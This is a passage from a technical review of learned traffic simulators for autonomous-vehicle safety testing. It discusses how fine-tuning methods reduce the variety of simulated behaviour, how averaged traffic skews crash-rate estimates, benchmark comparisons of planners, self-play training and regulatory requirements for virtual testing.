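*IntTrajSim* (Ranjan, Sengupta and colleagues, 2025) counted red-light violations in a simulator with a latent variable. The simulator was trained on six hours of rule-based SUMO traffic at a digital copy of a junction in Florida. In training, the latent variable comes from an encoder that receives the future, but in simulation it comes from a prior that receives only the past and the current scene, including the light. In one simulation of 1,026 vehicles, 169 ran a red light, compared with none in the SUMO traffic.

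A fault specific to the westbound approach seems a more likely cause of the traffic-light model's failure than type shift. Type shift should affect every approach, but 168 of the 169 violations were by westbound vehicles. The prior also receives the colour of the light, which removes the problem in the one-step model. Ranjan and colleagues suspect that the decoder failed to represent how the westbound vehicles behave.

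### A vehicle that the simulator does not control

A simulator can make a similar mistake without any types if it controls everyone in the scene during training. *Beyond Simulation* (Schofield, Elmahgiubi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from TrafficBots V1.5. When the simulator controlled every vehicle, the autonomous vehicle drove through a junction and the car behind followed. When the autonomous vehicle instead repeated its recorded path and stopped at a yellow light, the car behind hit it without reacting.

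They ran three simulators on 4,393 WOMD scenes, once with full control and once with the autonomous vehicle replaying its recording. They counted a scene as confused if the replay lowered the realism score by more than 0.05, either for the whole scene or for the other road users alone. TrafficBots V1.5 was confused in 16.7% of scenes, GUMP in 35.6% and SMART in 0.6%. For TrafficBots V1.5, the average change in score was 68% larger among road users who directly influence the autonomous vehicle than among those WOSAC normally scores.

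GUMP and SMART both use tokens, so a lasting type cannot explain the difference between them. Schofield and colleagues attribute the difference to training. GUMP and TrafficBots V1.5 were trained in closed loop with control over every road user, so the drivers in a scene could rely on one another to behave as the model predicted. SMART was trained in open loop on recorded movements.

The proposed remedy, control dropout, gives each road user a 10% chance of following its recorded path during closed-loop training. Like RTC, it exposes the policy to events that do not fit its plan. It reduced the confusion rate of TrafficBots V1.5 from 16.7% to 7.2%, while the realism score fell slightly, from 0.662 to 0.655. A developer who looked only at the realism score would have chosen the version without control dropout, even though it reacted worse to a vehicle outside its control.

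## Does fine-tuning simulators for realism narrow their behaviour?

Most of the highest-scoring simulators on the Waymo benchmark are trained in two stages. The first is behavioural cloning, which leaves the model prone to covariate shift in closed loop. The second is fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own rollouts to address this.

Those rollouts need a training target, and the recording is often the wrong one. Suppose the recorded driver turned left at the 70/30 junction but the simulated driver goes straight. If the target is the recorded position, the model learns to swerve left from a place where real drivers were going straight, which is averaging again. *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models* (Zhang, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) tested this on the token simulator SMART, using rollouts sampled from its five most probable tokens. The realism score fell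 from 0.758 to 0.648, or to 0.686 when training left out rollouts that strayed too far from the recording.

### Staying close to the recording

The method that Zhang and colleagues propose, CAT-K (closest among top K), keeps each training rollout near the recorded path.

1. SMART gives a probability to each of 2,048 movements, all half a second long.
2. From the 32 most probable, the simulator carries out the one that ends closest to the driver's next recorded position.
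3. The training target is whichever of all 2,048 movements would end closest to that position, however improbable the model made it.

On a sample of 880 scenes, CAT-K raised the realism score from 0.758 to 0.762, while the same amount of extra behavioural cloning raised it to 0.759.

CAT-K steers each training rollout towards its recorded future, which differs between recordings. About 30% of the targets at the junction are still left turns, so there is no obvious reason why CAT-K would change the split. It should reduce the variation within each manoeuvre, because it trains cars to return to the recorded path after a small deviation. Rare behaviour is more at risk. If running a red light is not among the 32 most probable movements, the simulated car brakes while the recorded car drives on. The later targets then train the model to make a car that is already stopping catch up with its recording.

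*RoaD* (Garcia-Cobo, Igl and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the procedure. At each step, the simulator samples several candidate movements and carries out the one closest to the recorded future. The finished rollout then serves as a new demonstration, with no separate target leading back to the recording. RoaD scored 0.7847 on the benchmark's test set, practically the same as CAT-K's 0.7846.

Because RoaD learns only from what the simulator did, it could lose rare behaviour quickly. Suppose a model correctly gives running a red light a probability of one in a thousand and decides in a single draw. With 64 candidates, the number Garcia-Cobo and colleagues used for a self-driving policy, there is only a 6% chance that at least one runs the light. In the other 94% of scenes where the recorded driver ran the light, the new demonstration shows a driver who stopped. After one round of fine-tuning,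 the probability would fall to about one in 16,000. Left turns at the junction would keep their frequency, because 64 candidates almost always include some that turn left and some that don't. Real manoeuvres develop over many draws, so the loss may be smaller in practice, but a method that selects from a limited sample will still tend to miss rare behaviour.

### Always taking the likeliest action

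When K is 1, CAT-K always chooses the most probable movement, whatever the recorded driver did. This variant had the lowest realism score of those Zhang and colleagues tested, 0.636.

Zhang and colleagues saw the cause more clearly in a second experiment, with a policy that drives one autonomous vehicle and chooses among 16 mixture components. Fine-tuning on the policy's most likely actions cut the average distance from the recording from 1.36 to 1.18 metres, but raised the off-road rate from 0.53% to 1.38%. With K set to 3, the distance was 1.31 metres and the off-road rate 0.35%. They explain that always taking the most likely action pulls every component towards the recorded path, so the components average different manoeuvres. As in the obstacle example, averaging brings the policy closer to the recordings but makes it drive worse.

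Some developers still fine-tune this way. *Apollo World* (2026) describes a simulator that carries out the most probable token at each step and compares its path with the recording. Fine-tuning then corrects the probability-weighted average of the 32 most probable movements. At the 70/30 junction, the simulated car would always go straight in these rollouts, so only the recordings with left turns would produce a large error. On its own, this loss would keep raising the probability of a left turn until it reached about half. But *Apollo World* also keeps the original training loss, which pulls the split back towards 70/30.

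Always taking the most likely action also makes it hard to compare several manoeuvres. *ForSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes a policy that proposes many candidate paths for each simulated car. To reward the good ones, it simulates where each path leads, with the car replanning at every step. If the car always follows its most likely new plan, a path that began with a slight move to the left soon returns to the lane, because the policy corrects small deviations. The paths converge on the dominant manoeuvre and earn similar rewards, so the policy learns little about the alternatives.

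ForSim instead follows whichever new plan is closest to the path the branch started with. Cars made more progress along their routes under this rule than when they followed the most likely plan (1,005 against 911 on the paper's measure). Chen and colleagues show the collapse in example scenes but don't measure how much variety it removes. They also criticise CAT-K for learning only one kind of behaviour per rollout. This criticism holds for a single scene, but not for a dataset in which similar scenes end differently.

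### Rewarding the benchmark score

Reinforcement learning needs only a reward for each finished rollout, not a target for each movement. The choice of reward determines which behaviours the policy keeps after fine-tuning.

Ahmadi and colleagues argue against rewarding closeness to the recording, because if a simulated car gets into a dangerous situation that the recorded driver never faced, returning abruptly to the recorded path may be the wrong response. In their tests on SMART, a reward for closeness left the realism score unchanged. A reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road lowered the score from 0.7804 to 0.7786 and raised the error of the closest rollout (minADE) from 1.30 to 1.35 metres.

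Their own method, RLFTSim, rewards the WOSAC realism score itself. That score belongs to a group of rollouts, so they calculate how much each one contributes:

Rᵢ = (1/N) Σⱼ M₋ⱼ − M₋ᵢ

Here N is the number of rollouts in the group, and M₋ᵢ is the group's realism score without rollout i. A rollout receives a positive reward if removing it lowers the score more than removing an average one would. This reward raised the realism score from 0.7804 to 0.7830.

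The reward can favour variety, since a rollout that covers a missing speed or distance raises the group's score. But WOSAC also favours the more common manoeuvre, so RLFTSim's reward does too. Suppose the score is just the share of rollouts that match the recorded manoeuvre, and each group has four rollouts, as in RLFTSim's training. The reward for going straight is then higher than the reward for turning left by ⅓ when the recorded driver went straight, and lower by ⅓ when the recorded driver turned left. At the 70/30 junction, going straight therefore earns 0.13 more on average, whatever the simulator's current split, so the reward keeps pushing the simulator towards always going straight.

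A penalty for moving away from the original model limits this push. Ahmadi and colleagues aim for a KL divergence of 0.01 nats. If that target applied to the choice of manoeuvre as a whole, the share going straight could rise from 70% to only about 76%. If it applied separately to each half-second movement, the shift could be larger.

Pei, Shi and Shen (2025) also reward the realism score in *Advancing Multi-Agent Traffic Simulation via R1-Style Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*. They train their simulator, SMART-R1, to make an action more probable if the score exceeds 0.77 and less probable if it falls short. They use a similar penalty and found that making it much weaker or much stronger lowered realism. They run the reinforcement learning between two rounds of CAT-K, and explain that the last round brings the simulator back towards the recorded distribution.

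On a 2% validation sample, the realism score rose from 0.7734 after the first round of CAT-K to 0.7740 after reinforcement learning and 0.7746 after the final round. Ahmadi and colleagues report a standard error of 0.0003 on the full validation set, which implies about 0.002 on a sample of this size. Both gains are smaller than that, although comparisons on the same scenes are more precise. Reinforcement learning also raised minADE from 1.40 to 1.42 metres, which could mean that some recorded manoeuvres had become rarer in the rollouts. Pei and colleagues did not measure variety and offer only example scenes as evidence of it.

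Ahmadi and colleagues warn that the realism score is only a proxy for realism, and that the leading results may be levelling off partly because of faults in the score. Optimising a simulator directly for the score makes those faults matter more, because the simulator learns whatever raises the score.

### A discriminator for each pair of road users

In a scene with many simulated cars, GAIL's discriminator can penalise a driver for other drivers' mistakes. If two nearby cars collide, the scene looks artificial, so a third driver who did nothing wrong also receives a low reward. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *DecompGAIL* that training became less stable as the discriminator received more neighbours as input.

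They split the discriminator into two parts. One receives a driver's movements and the map, and the other receives the driver and one neighbour at a time. The driver's reward is

rᵢ = −log(1 − Sᵢ) − Σⱼ wᵢⱼ log(1 − Iᵢⱼ)

where Sᵢ is the first part's estimate that driver i's movements on the map are real, Iᵢⱼ is the second part's estimate for driver i and neighbour j, and the weight wᵢⱼ shrinks with distance. Each driver also receives a share of its neighbours' rewards, which discourages it from driving well at their expense. On a sample of validation scenes, this raised the realism score from 0.7836 to 0.7889 and the collision component from 0.967 to 0.984.

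Guo and colleagues object that CAT-K's training data stay tied to the recordings. Their method, DecompGAIL, compares rollouts with recorded traffic as a whole, so it does not pull a car towards one path. Like other forms of GAIL, it can reward only manoeuvres that the policy tries, but they keep a behavioural cloning loss during fine-tuning, which should help to preserve manoeuvres that it does not try. On the official leaderboard, DecompGAIL had a minADE of 1.42 metres, compared with 1.39 for the original SMART. Guo and colleagues attribute the high minADE to an objective that matches distributions instead of distances, but losing manoeuvres would also raise it.

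### How much variety was lost?

In July 2026, Hwang and colleagues compared SMART with four fine-tuned versions of it on 4% of the WOMD validation scenes. They measured variety with Cross-Pair Diversity (CPD), the average distance between rollouts of the same scene.

| Simulator | Realism score | minADE | CPD | Change in CPD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.7807 | 1.32 m | 0.1655 | – |
| With CAT-K | 0.7842 | 1.30 m | 0.1491 | −10% |
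| With RoaD | 0.7847 | 1.26 m | 0.1585 | −4% |
| With RLFTSim | 0.7848 | 1.30 m | 0.1510 | −9% |
| With DecompGAIL | 0.7854 | 1.29 m | 0.1420 | −14% |

All four methods made the simulator slightly more realistic and less varied. A larger gain in realism does not require a larger loss of variety, since RoaD increased realism more than CAT-K did and reduced variety less. Hwang and colleagues did not measure SMART-R1.

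This comparison comes from the makers of a rival simulator, Flow-ERD, and supports their case for it. They report no margin of error for CPD. Their version of DecompGAIL may not match the one on the leaderboard, because its minADE was lower than SMART's, while the leaderboard entry's was higher. They also give only one result for each fine-tuned version, and looser sampling might recover some of the lost spread.

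CPD also counts drift, which fine-tuning is supposed to remove. The fall in minADE for all four versions suggests that some of the lost spread was error. But minADE is an average over all road users, most of whom do something ordinary, so losing a rare U-turn would barely change it. V-CPD, which removes the contribution of vehicles that collide or cross the road edge, could separate some of the error from real variety, but Hwang and colleagues report it only for their own simulator.

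The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model. Applying RoaD to their own flow model instead of SMART reduced its CPD by 12%, from 0.1858 to 0.1639. Models that start with more varied behaviour may lose more of that variety.

### Adding an entropy bonus

Flow-ERD fine-tunes this flow model by a method called entropy-regularised distillation. It starts from the reverse KL divergence, which hardly notices missing manoeuvres. To discourage collapse, Hwang and colleagues subtract a bonus for entropy, so that a more varied simulator has a lower loss:

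J = KL(q ‖ p) − γ H(q)

Here q is the distribution of the simulator's rollouts from a given starting situation, p is the distribution in the data, H is entropy and γ sets the size of the bonus. Since H(q) = −Σ q log q, the loss equals

J = (1 + γ) Σ q log q − Σ q log p

Let β = 1/(1 + γ). Dividing both sides by 1 + γ gives

J/(1 + γ) = Σ q log q − Σ q log p^β = KL(q ‖ p_β) − log Z

where p_β = p^β/Z, and Z = Σ p^β is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Fine-tuning cannot change Z, so the loss is lowest when q equals p_β. Adding the entropy bonus therefore amounts to matching the data distribution raised to the power β, an operation known as tempering. With no bonus, β is 1 and the target is the data distribution itself. As β approaches zero, the target gives every behaviour in the data the same probability.

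Hwang and colleagues can't calculate the probability of a whole rollout from a flow model, so they estimate how a small change to an action would affect its log-probability. They get this estimate for real traffic from a frozen copy of the original model, and for the simulator from a second copy that they keep retraining on the simulator's latest rollouts. Fine-tuning then moves the simulated actions in the direction of β times the first estimate minus the second.

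The frozen copy stands in for real traffic, so the method cannot restore a manoeuvre that the original model had already lost. The updates also use only the first two seconds of each rollout, although the benchmark scores eight seconds.

| Flow model | Realism score | CPD |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.7836 | 0.1858 |
| Fine-tuned, β = 1.0 | 0.7876 | 0.1684 |
| Fine-tuned, β = 0.99 | 0.7869 | 0.1828 |

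Without the bonus, fine-tuning cut CPD by 9%. With β at 0.99, it cut CPD by less than 2% and kept more than four fifths of the gain in realism.

Lowering β from 1.0 to 0.98 raised CPD by 0.0202 and V-CPD by 0.0189, so little of the recovered spread came from crashes or cars leaving the road. Some of it came from different manoeuvres. In one scene, the autonomous vehicle went straight on in almost every SMART rollout. With Flow-ERD at a β of 1.0, its driving varied more but the manoeuvres stayed the same, while at 0.99 the rare U-turns returned. The entropy of the mix of manoeuvres also rose steadily as β fell.

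### What tempering does to frequencies

Tempering raises the odds between two behaviours to the power β. If 90% of drivers go straight and 10% turn, the odds are 9 to 1. With β at 0.5, they become 3 to 1, so the simulator turns in 25% of rollouts. The table also shows the effect on a behaviour that occurs one time in a thousand.

| β | Turn (10% in the data) | Rare behaviour (0.1% in the data) |
|---|---|---|
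| 1.0 | 10% | 0.10% |
| 0.99 | 10.2% | 0.107% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.1% |

Strong tempering restores coverage by distorting frequencies, and it distorts the rarest behaviour most. At 0.5, the turn occurs 2.5 times as often as it should, and the rare behaviour about 31 times as often. At 0.99, both frequencies are almost unchanged.

These figures treat each manoeuvre as a single action. A real manoeuvre covers a range of similar paths, and tempering favours manoeuvres with a wider range. Flow-ERD plans a vehicle's movement with two numbers at each of 20 steps. If those 40 numbers varied independently, and varied twice as much during a turn as when going straight, a β of 0.99 would raise the share of turns from 10% to 13%. The real effect should be smaller, because steering at each step depends heavily on steering at the previous one, but the distortion can clearly exceed the table's figures.

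Even so, such a small change in the target seems unlikely to explain why CPD rose by almost 9% when β was lowered from 1.0 to 0.99. With β at 1.0, perfect training would match the data and lose none of its variety. In practice, training with reverse KL tends to drop manoeuvres that the simulator seldom samples, and the entropy bonus probably works mainly by counteracting this. The right value of β would then depend on how much a particular simulator narrows during training, which the formula can't predict.

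A developer could choose β by comparing how often each manoeuvre occurs in the rollouts and in the recordings. Hwang and colleagues instead report the entropy of the mix of manoeuvres, which is highest when all manoeuvres are equally common. Their results show that U-turns came back, but not whether they are as frequent as in real driving.

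## What does averaged traffic do to a safety estimate for an autonomous vehicle?

Averaged traffic can leave out the behaviour that makes a vehicle crash, so that a dangerous vehicle looks safe. It can also cause crashes that would never happen on the road. Both errors are possible because a crash rate is an average over everything that other road users might do. In slightly simplified notation, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, write it as

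R = Σₓ p(x) · P(crash | x)

Here x is one way the traffic could unfold, including where everyone starts and what the surrounding vehicles do at each step. It occurs on the road with probability p(x), and P(crash | x) is the probability that the vehicle under test crashes in that traffic.

A simulator generates traffic with its own probabilities, q(x), so the error in its estimate is

Σₓ (q(x) − p(x)) · P(crash | x)

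Situations that the vehicle always handles safely add nothing to the error in the safety estimate, however unrealistic the simulator makes them, but a rare and dangerous behaviour can account for all of it.

### The average gap and the average outcome

Suppose the vehicle under test is joining a motorway and needs a 12-metre gap. Of the drivers already on the motorway, 98% leave it 30 metres and 2% leave it 8 metres. The vehicle commits to the merge before it can tell which gap it will get, so every 8-metre gap leads to a conflict. In 10,000 merges with real drivers, there are 200 conflicts on average.

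The average gap is 0.98 × 30 + 0.02 × 8 = 29.56 metres. If every simulated driver leaves this gap, 10,000 merges produce no conflicts. The risk at the average gap would equal the average risk across drivers only if risk changed linearly with the gap, but here a conflict is certain below 12 metres and never happens above it.

A simulator that keeps only the most common behaviour leaves a 30-metre gap every time and also produces no conflicts. Adding random variation may not help either. A Gaussian with the right mean and standard deviation (3.08 metres) produces a gap below 12 metres about once in 170 million merges.

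More simulation runs only make the developer more confident in the wrong estimate. After 10,000 merges without a conflict, the usual 95% upper limit on the conflict rate is 0.03%, but the true rate is nearly 70 times that. The limit accounts for sampling error, but it is valid only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones.

Comparisons between vehicles fail in the same way. If a second vehicle needs only 7 metres, it has no conflicts with real drivers, while the first vehicle has 200 conflicts. In averaged traffic neither vehicle has any, so the test results give the developer no reason to prefer the safer one.

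### Crashes that no human would cause

Now suppose the motorway drivers start out level with the merging vehicle. Half of them speed up and end 20 metres ahead of it, and the other half drop back 20 metres behind. The vehicle merges safely every time. A simulated driver that averages the two behaviours stays alongside, so a vehicle that relies on the other driver to make room has a conflict in every merge.

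Learned road users also make errors unrelated to averaging. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* reports a collision rate of 6.1% when the token simulator SMART controlled every road user in WOMD scenes. Most of these collisions were avoidable, because another policy had a rate of 0.2% under the same conditions. In the 2023 tests by Igl and colleagues, even the best policy collided several times as often as recorded traffic.

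Some learned traffic collides about as often as real traffic. In the simulator built by Peng and colleagues, the surrounding cars collided with one another at a rate of 0.44%, compared with 0.40% in the recordings. Rule-based IDM cars collided less often than the recorded cars, at a rate of 0.17%.

Counting only the crashes that were the tested vehicle's fault does not remove every false crash, because the rules for assigning fault assume that the other driver behaved plausibly. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) adapts rules from an existing benchmark under which a moving vehicle is at fault whenever it hits a stationary one. If a simulated car stops in the middle of a clear road for no reason, the vehicle that runs into it is counted as at fault.

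### Do measured results change with the traffic?

Three recent studies ran the same planners through the same scenes with different traffic. A planner is the part of an autonomous vehicle's software that chooses its path.

Distelzweig and colleagues selected 1,000 WOMD scenes with many interactions and tested each planner with eight kinds of traffic. PDM-Closed, a planner that follows written rules, simulates 15 candidate paths and takes the best. Another planner learned by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which copies of one policy control all the cars. SMART was used both as a planner and to generate traffic. A hybrid planner uses PDM-Closed until none of its candidate paths is acceptable, then switches to the self-play policy.

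The table gives the share of scenes with an at-fault collision for six of the eight kinds of traffic.

| Planner | Self-play cars | IDM cars | SMART cars | Replayed cars | All "normal" | Mixed styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 0.9% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 3.1% | 4.4% | 5.8% |
| Self-play | 0.5% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 21.2% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| SMART | 3.5% | 14.3% | 4.3% | 8.7% | 22.9% | 26.7% |
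| Hybrid | 0.3% | 0.8% | 2.3% | 11.5% | 2.8% | 2.6% |

The self-play planner looked safer than PDM-Closed when driving among copies of itself, but it was at fault almost seven times as often among replayed cars. Replayed cars never give way, which must explain some of those collisions, but the planner's rate was also eight or nine times higher with IDM and SMART cars, which do react. Over 100 billion training steps, its collisions with IDM cars stayed about ten times as common as collisions with copies of itself and showed no steady improvement.

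PDM-Closed's rates are low partly because it attempts little. With replayed traffic, it reached its destination in only 21% of scenes, compared with 64% for the self-play planner.

Most of these comparisons change the whole traffic model, so they cannot isolate the effect of diversity. The last two columns come closer because the same network controls the cars in both. Each car is given a set of numbers that makes it aggressive, normal or cautious. One test uses only normal cars, and the other mixes all three styles.

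The mixture raised SMART's collision rate by 3.8 percentage points and PDM-Closed's by 1.4, which put PDM-Closed behind the self-play planner. Assuming the two sets of runs are independent, the increase is about twice its standard error for SMART and 1.4 times for PDM-Closed. In another 1,000 scenes, chosen at random, no planner's rate changed by more than 0.4 points.

So this experiment gives only weak evidence that mixing styles matters. It is also a poor test of the problem in the merge example, because the three styles appear in roughly equal numbers, whatever their shares on real roads, and none represents a small, dangerous minority.

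Gentler traffic does not always make a test easier. Of the three styles, cautious traffic caused the most at-fault collisions for every planner. SMART's rate was 35.7% among cautious cars and 17.9% among aggressive ones. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that SMART's model of interaction is badly calibrated for drivers who yield. Cautious cars drive slowly and often stop, which puts them in the way of a planner that predicts they will move on.

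### Two studies with opposite rankings

The nuPlan benchmark tests planners in scenes from about 1,300 hours of recorded driving, usually with IDM traffic. Peng and colleagues replaced that traffic with their learned cars, and *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) replaced it with a version of SMART trained on nuPlan. Both studies used the benchmark's set of hard scenes and a score out of 100 that combines safety, progress and comfort. Diffusion-Planner and PlanTF are planners trained by imitation.

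| Driver | Peng: IDM | Peng: learned | Hagedorn: IDM | Hagedorn: learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded human path | 68.8 | 85.9 | 69 | 64 |
| PDM-Closed | 75.2 | 67.3 | 76 | 74 |
| Diffusion-Planner | 68.8 | 75.7 | 68 | 63 |
| PlanTF | 60.3 | 73.4 | 59 | 58 |

The studies report similar scores with IDM traffic but different results when learned traffic replaces it. With the traffic from Peng and colleagues, both imitation planners go from trailing PDM-Closed to outscoring it. With SMART traffic, PDM-Closed stays at least 11 points ahead of both. Peng and colleagues conclude that IDM traffic had hidden the strengths of learned planners, but that conclusion evidently depends on which learned traffic replaces it.

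The first row suggests a reason. Peng and colleagues let their model control only the cars that interact most with the vehicle under test, while the rest replay their recorded paths. This should favour any planner that drives much as the recorded driver did. The recorded path itself gained 17 points in their study but lost five in the other.

Hagedorn and colleagues also made SMART always choose its most probable movement, so that each test would be repeatable. The resulting traffic reacts more realistically than IDM cars do, but it lacks the variety that sampling would provide. The study therefore measures the effect of a better traffic model, but not the effect of more diverse traffic. The researchers name random behaviour as a next step.

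The planners' scores changed most in scenes that required a lane change through dense traffic. CaRL, a planner trained by reinforcement learning with IDM cars, fell from 66 points to 29 when SMART controlled the traffic, and two imitation planners fell from 61 to zero. There were only ten such scenes, so the exact figures mean little. On the standard set of 1,090 scenes, no planner lost more than eight points.

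Together, the three studies show that the choice of traffic model can change how planners rank. They provide much less evidence about the effect of diversity, because none of them tested the effect in the merge example directly by removing a rare behaviour from a single traffic model and measuring the change in crash rate.

### Finding failures and estimating rates

How much a flaw in the simulated traffic matters depends on what the developer wants from the simulation. A developer looking for failures needs simulated road users that cover the range of human behaviour. If 8-metre gaps appear in half of all simulated merges instead of 2%, the developer discovers any problem the vehicle has with them almost at once. But the same simulator would overstate the conflict rate by a factor of 25.

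Developers can search for failures directly. *Test Automation for Interactive Scenarios via Promptable Traffic Simulation* (2025) varies the goals of a simulated driver using Bayesian optimisation, a method that chooses each new trial from the results of earlier ones. In these trials, the tested planner drove as if the car in front would hold its speed, and was likely to hit that car if it braked. The search found more dangerous behaviour than random sampling did with the same number of trials. The results identify possible failures but don't measure how often they would occur.

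Tests with chosen scenarios also don't measure how often a vehicle would crash on the road. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), the open-source driving system Autoware crashed in 55 of 99 simulated encounters with a left-turning vehicle and in 34 of 74 with a vehicle merging into a roundabout. The testers deliberately included high-risk cases, so Autoware would not necessarily crash in 56% of left-turn encounters on the road.

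Autoware passed the test for cars cutting in, with no crashes in 36 cases, but it overreacted in 81% of them. Liu and colleagues warn that hard braking can lead to a rear-end collision. How often that happens depends on how closely people follow and how quickly they react, so estimating it also requires a spread of human behaviour.

For this reason, Liu and colleagues combine the scenario tests with a separate test that estimates crash rates in naturalistic traffic, using importance sampling to produce rare events more often. Such an estimate needs distributional realism in each situation. If simulated drivers leave a gap of 8 metres in 4% of merges instead of the real 2%, the estimated conflict rate doubles. The estimate is too low if they match the 2% overall but leave that gap only where the vehicle under test has room to wait.

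A driving policy needs to train among drivers who behave in varied ways, but each behaviour need not be as common in training as it is on the road. A dangerous cut-in that a driver meets once in several years would hardly appear in training at its natural rate, so a developer may want to include far more of them. But if the other drivers in training usually refuse to make room, the policy may become too cautious to merge at all.

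### Can self-play replace imitation?

If training partners don't have to match human frequencies, perhaps they don't have to come from human data. Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner and colleagues described in 2025, supports this view. It learned to drive entirely by self-play, over ten days and 1.6 billion simulated kilometres. According to *CaRL* (2025), it outperformed PDM-Closed on nuPlan with reactive traffic.

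Gigaflow produces varied driving by randomising rewards. Distelzweig and colleagues used a version of the method to produce their aggressive, normal and cautious cars. At the start of each training episode, every simulated driver draws ten random numbers that define its rewards. One is a speed limit between 5 and 50 metres per second. Another sets the main penalty for a collision, from zero to three, and a third sets how many seconds from a collision the driver tries to stay. The policy receives its own numbers as input and learns the best behaviour for each combination. It therefore trains among hurried, careless and extremely careful drivers, including some more extreme than any in the recordings.

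The strongest argument for self-play is that it covers situations missing from recordings. Early in training, the other cars drive almost at random, so the policy has to handle many kinds of mistakes. The policy also learns in closed loop from the results of its own driving, which avoids the covariate shift of behavioural cloning.

The objection to self-play is that copies of a policy can develop shared habits that people do not have. A policy rewarded only for reaching its destination safely might learn to drive in reverse or on the wrong side of the road if all the other cars adapt. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes an attempt to build on Gigaflow's ideas with a map of Tartu, in Estonia. The policies showed the varied styles the rewards were meant to produce, and they negotiated junctions without collisions in tests designed for this. But they ignored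 stop signs, exploited a flaw in the reward at traffic lights and relied too heavily on other vehicles to cooperate. They also fell short of Gigaflow on two standard benchmarks. Their training used a single city and less computation, so the shortfall may be due more to scale than to self-play.

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* proposes a compromise. Its developers first trained a policy by behavioural cloning on as little as 30 minutes of recorded driving. They then trained a new policy by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the cloned one:

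L = L_RL + λ · E[ KL(τ ‖ π) ]

L_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss, τ is the cloned policy, π is the new policy and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The forward divergence heavily penalises π for ruling out actions that τ would take. The average is over situations that π itself reaches, so π gets human guidance even in states missing from the recordings.

They tested the policies among replayed human drivers in 10,000 new scenes. Plain self-play caused at-fault collisions in 2.1% of the scenes, and adding 30 minutes of human data reduced this to about 0.7%. SMART, which was trained on the whole dataset and then fine-tuned, caused them in 1.6%. The human data also made collisions milder. The number of collisions that changed the vehicle's speed by more than 15 miles per hour fell from about 50 to about one.

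The anchored policy also drove less hurriedly, taking an average of 64 steps to finish a scene, compared with 38 for plain self-play. Its realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725. SMART still scored higher on realism, at 0.755, although it collided more.

These results show that a little human data improves basic self-play, but not that it beats Gigaflow's randomised rewards, because the plain self-play policy in the comparison had a very simple reward and none of Gigaflow's randomisation. The paper also acknowledges that replayed drivers are a limited stand-in for people. *SPACeR* (2025) also anchors self-play to human behaviour, but uses a large token model trained on recordings instead of a small cloned policy.

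In a further test, policies trained only among replayed drivers had at-fault collision rates of 0.2–0.3% with those drivers, but 0.8–1.2% among copies of themselves. Like the self-play planner tested by Distelzweig and colleagues, they did best with the kind of traffic they had trained in.

### Self-play cars as test traffic

Some researchers propose self-play for the simulated road users as well. *TerraZero* (2026) trains them without human demonstrations, randomising their rewards, vehicle handling and traffic density. It evaluates them on Waymo's realism benchmark. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) trained varied drivers on 22 American motorway maps, then tested them in 512 scenes from a separate set of real motorway recordings. These drivers did much better than an earlier self-play method, but that result does not show how they compare with traffic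 learned by imitation.

Such traffic could be very useful for finding failures, since a developer can make a driver as reckless as necessary. It is less suitable for estimating crash rates, because the share of careless drivers depends on the range from which the developer draws the collision penalty, and nothing in self-play makes that share match the one on real roads. The driving is also less humanlike. On the interactive scenes, the three styles built by Distelzweig and colleagues had realism scores of 0.68 to 0.69, compared with 0.74 for SMART and 0.80 for the recordings.

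### What developers publish and what regulators ask

Developers intend to use simulated road users for safety decisions. Montali and colleagues, who work at Waymo, call safety validation with realistic simulated traffic one of the most promising uses of simulation. But companies publish little about how they check that traffic. Liu and colleagues reviewed disclosures by Waymo, Cruise and Aurora and found that the companies describe their safety processes in general terms, while the details of the tests are largely inaccessible. Waymo's account, for example, divides hazards into those of the system's architecture, behaviour and operation in service.

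Waymo's public benchmark does not fill this gap, because a good score on it is not evidence about the traffic a company uses to approve its own software.

The EU's rules on approving fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) address virtual testing more directly. They allow simulation as evidence if the manufacturer can show that its tools are credible, which is assessed on five properties: capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose. United Nations guidelines on assessing automated driving use the same five.

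These headings are broad enough that a manufacturer could satisfy much of the demand for accuracy by reproducing physical tests. On a test track, a target car cuts in at a programmed speed and distance, and the simulation should predict how the vehicle responds. A close match is evidence that the simulated sensors, brakes and tyres are accurate, which supports the term P(crash | x) in the crash rate. It provides no evidence about p(x), how often people cut in like that. In the merge example, a simulator could perfectly predict the outcome of an 8-metre gap on the track and still produce no conflicts in simulated traffic, because none of its drivers ever leaves a gap that small.

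## How can a simulator reproduce rare dangerous behaviour at the right rate?

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain so few crashes that a model can fit them closely and still get the crash rate wrong by a large factor. According to *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, human drivers in Michigan have about three crashes per million miles. At that rate, a car driven at 30 miles per hour for 574 hours, the total length of the traffic recordings in WOMD, would cover about 17,000 miles and have only a 5% chance of crashing. A developer who wants simulated drivers to make dangerous mistakes at the right rate therefore needs other evidence, such as police reports, and a way to build it into the simulator.

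### Why a good fit can miss the danger

*Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) attributes the difficulty to how networks learn. Training adjusts the network slightly after each batch of examples. If a dangerous event occurs in one example in a million, almost every batch lacks it, and random variation in ordinary driving obscures what the network could learn from the rare example. Liu and Feng prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an adjustment computed from all the examples then has at least a million times the variance of one that ignores the ordinary examples.

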